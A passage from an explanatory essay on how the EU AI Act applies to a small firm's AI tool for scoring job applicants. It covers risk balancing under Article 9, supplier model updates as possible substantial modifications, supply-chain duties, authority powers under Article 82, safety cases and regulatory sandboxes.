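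Alerts to the recruiter raise a similar problem. Suppose the recruiter has an hour to check doubtful scores. With 20 alerts, 10 of them real errors, she has three minutes for each and catches six errors. If the firm sets the tool to flag more scores, the tool raises 120 alerts, 24 of them real errors. She then has 30 seconds for each, and if she catches 15 per cent of the errors, she finds fewer than four. The second version would do better on a checklist item about whether the tool warns the user about doubtful results.

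### Article 9 and the overall judgement

Article 9(4) addresses these conflicts by requiring the provider to consider how the requirements interact and to find "an appropriate balance" in the measures it takes to meet them. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe any trade-offs. The firm therefore has to record why it chose 20 alerts over 120, but the Act doesn't tell it which to choose.

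Article 9(5) also sets an order for dealing with risks. The provider first reduces them through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for those it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So if the firm could feasibly remove a bias from the tool, it can't leave the bias in and warn recruiters about it instead. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

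The residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigation, has to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall, and small risks add up. Suppose the risk file lists 12 ways in which the tool might wrongly exclude a good applicant, from a misread date to an unfamiliar foreign degree. The firm has reduced each to 1 per cent and considers that acceptable. If the 12 are independent, the tool will wrongly exclude about 11 per cent of good applicants (1 − 0.99^12). If they tend to affect the same people, the total is lower, but someone who studied abroad and took a career break may have very little chance with any employer that uses the tool.

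The firm needs something to compare the 11 per cent with. If recruiters working alone wrongly exclude 15 per cent, the tool looks like an improvement, unless most of the people it excludes belong to one group.

Article 8 adds an external standard, the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If well-established methods would bring the figure down to 6 per cent, the firm will struggle to defend 11, whatever its own risk policy allows. Once providers commonly test such tools by submitting the same CV under different names, a firm that has never done so has a weak case, even if no checklist mentions the test. But the firm doesn't have to adopt a technique that researchers published last month. Article 8 doesn't fix a date for measuring the state of the art. Since Article 9 requires regular reviews throughout the tool's life, the firm should probably compare the tool with the current state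 of the art at each review.

### The supplier changes the model

In March 2028, the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. On the firm's test set, accuracy rises from 87 to 89 per cent overall but falls from 84 to 76 per cent for applicants with foreign degrees. Nobody at the firm has changed anything, and all 12 spreadsheets still show L5. But the reports on accuracy, bias and security and the training for recruiters still describe the old model.

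The firm has to work out whether this is a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines that as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The answer therefore depends largely on what the firm wrote before launch. If it described how it would test new model versions and what results it would accept, a version within those limits is probably not a substantial modification. A warning that the model may change should not be enough, because the firm would not have assessed any change.

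Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. Covering more future changes in the first assessment means more testing before launch but less reassessment later, some of which would fall to the provider's customers.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. A planned update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even if the second is unchanged. The same could happen here if an employer's scheduling software invites everyone who scores above 70 and the new model gives most people five points fewer. Some applicants would lose an interview although they are just as suitable as before.

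The European Commission plans separate guidelines on substantial modification and on monitoring after sale, in addition to its guidelines on the requirements and the supply chain. The firm would need all four to deal with this update. An example that followed a single model change through all of them would help small providers a lot.

### A customer changes the purpose

Customers can also change the tool. In Schnurr's recruitment example, a retailer takes a system assessed for ranking outside applicants and uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion. It adds attendance records, performance reviews and a feature that analyses videos from candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. Under Article 25, the retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and have to carry out its own conformity assessment.

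Smaller changes are harder to classify. The table lists four that Schnurr leaves open, with an assessment of what would probably decide each one.

| Change | What would probably decide it |
|---|---|
| The customer uses the tool for every job it advertises | Whether the intended purpose covers those jobs |
| The customer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off | Whether the firm tested that range of settings |
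| The customer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Whether the firm planned for this and limited shifts between groups |
| The firm moves to a new version of the model | Whether the new version stays within limits set before launch |

The firm can prevent some of these problems by blocking settings it has not tested. It can also log the type of job and the settings used, since Article 12 requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications. A retailer may well not realise that it has become a provider, but a log entry such as "store manager, internal promotion" would at least alert the firm, if the firm can access the logs.

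### What suppliers must hand over

When the retailer becomes the provider, the firm stops being the provider of that system but still has to cooperate. The Omnibus specifies that cooperation includes providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation.

An initial provider doesn't have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The company behind a general-purpose chatbot can use that exception, but the firm probably can't, because the tool it sold was already high-risk.

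The firm depends mainly on its written agreement with the supplier for information about the underlying model. Under Article 25(4), that agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The supplier can't rely on the exception for systems not meant for high-risk use, because it belongs to a different paragraph. But a firm of eight people has little bargaining power against a company with millions of customers. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which the firm could cite when negotiating. Article 25(4) also covers general-purpose models under free and open-source licences, but a firm that simply downloads one may find nobody to sign an agreement with.

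A clause requiring advance notice of model changes would help the firm most. If the supplier gives 14 days' notice and a full retest with recruiters takes five weeks, the firm has to switch the tool off for three weeks or run it on a model it hasn't finished testing. A right to keep using the old version for two months would give the firm time to finish the retest.

### What an authority can still do

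Anyone who thinks the tool breaks the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority can demand the documentation and the data sets. It can also get the source code if that is necessary and other checks have not been enough. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. An equality body can ask for a technical test of the tool when the documents don't show whether discrimination has occurred.

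If the authority finds that a risky tool also breaks the Act, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. If the tool complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights and then act under Article 82, as in the exam scorer example. The firm must apply the required measures to every affected system on the EU market. The Commission reviews the national measures and decides whether they are justified.

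Such a case can exist even though Article 9 already requires the residual risk to be acceptable, because the provider makes that judgement with what it knows before sale, and only for risks it can reasonably reduce. Suppose each of five shop chains in a town wrongly rejects a fifth of good applicants. If their recruiters decide independently, about 3 good applicants in 10,000 would fail at all five (0.2^5). If all five chains buy the same tool, no less accurate than the recruiters, and follow its scores, up to 2,000 would. Each sale might be lawful, but a good applicant with an unusual CV can no longer find shop work in that town. The authority could require the chains to interview some low-scoring applicants chosen at random.

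Under Article 82, an authority can intervene even when a system fully complies with the Act, so a completed checklist can't guarantee that it won't. The checklists are still useful because they help the firm show quickly what it tested.

### A safety case

A safety case is one way to judge the tool as a whole. It is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with one claim, for example that the tool is acceptably safe for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs in Austria, with a recruiter checking doubtful scores. Supporting claims follow, each with its evidence and the conditions that would defeat the claim.

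| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly excludes few good applicants | Test on applications with corrected decisions | A new model version |
| No group suffers far more of the errors | Results for each group, with intervals | A customer with very different applicants |
| Recruiters correct more errors than they add | Test with real recruiters | Many more alerts per hour |
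| The remaining risk is acceptable overall | Comparison with recruiters working alone, and applicants' views | Most local employers using the same tool |

When the supplier changes the model in March, a reader can immediately see which claims are no longer supported. The 12 spreadsheets don't show this because nothing links a row on accuracy to a row on oversight.

Dangerous industries have long used safety cases. Britain began to require them for offshore installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. It is hard to tell how many accidents they have prevented, because Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time.

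Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

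This objection is serious, especially for a small firm under pressure to launch. The best protection is probably a reader whose job is to find the weakest claim and who loses nothing if the launch is delayed. The reader's review would be the main extra work, because the technical documentation already has to contain much of the evidence. The argument could fit on a few pages, and a weak claim would be easier to hide in a longer one.

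### Testing in a regulatory sandbox

The other way is to test the tool before launch in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision. The Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, its own or a shared one, in operation by 2 August 2027. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests with real applicants. Access is normally free for small companies. The authority explains what it expects and writes a report on the results at the end. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage the experiment causes.

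The main advantage is that someone outside the firm examines the tool before launch, which Annex VI does not provide for. Market surveillance authorities must also take the exit report "positively into account". But the report is not a certificate, so the firm still has to assess its own tool, and the report becomes much less informative once the supplier replaces the model.

Most of the experience with sandboxes comes from finance. Giulio Cornelli and other economists found in 2020 that firms in Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after joining, compared with firms that had not joined. This is good evidence that sandboxes help companies find investors, but it doesn't show that they reduce harm to customers. The guides from Spain's AI sandbox are not evidence about harm either.

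A short trial can also miss rare problems. If the firm tests the tool on 400 applicants and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 40,000 applicants a year, that would be about 300 people. Sandboxes also take a lot of officials' time, so places will be limited. An authority that has spent months helping a firm may find it harder to act against the firm's product later.

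The timing is tight too. The authority has up to three months to answer an application, so if a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and the firm applies that day, it might not hear until early November 2027. That would leave about two months for testing before the planned January launch. To use that time well, the firm could write a short safety case and ask the authority to concentrate on the claim with the weakest evidence. That is probably the claim that recruiters correct more errors than they add, because the firm can test accuracy in its own office but needs real recruiters, with their usual workload, to test oversight.
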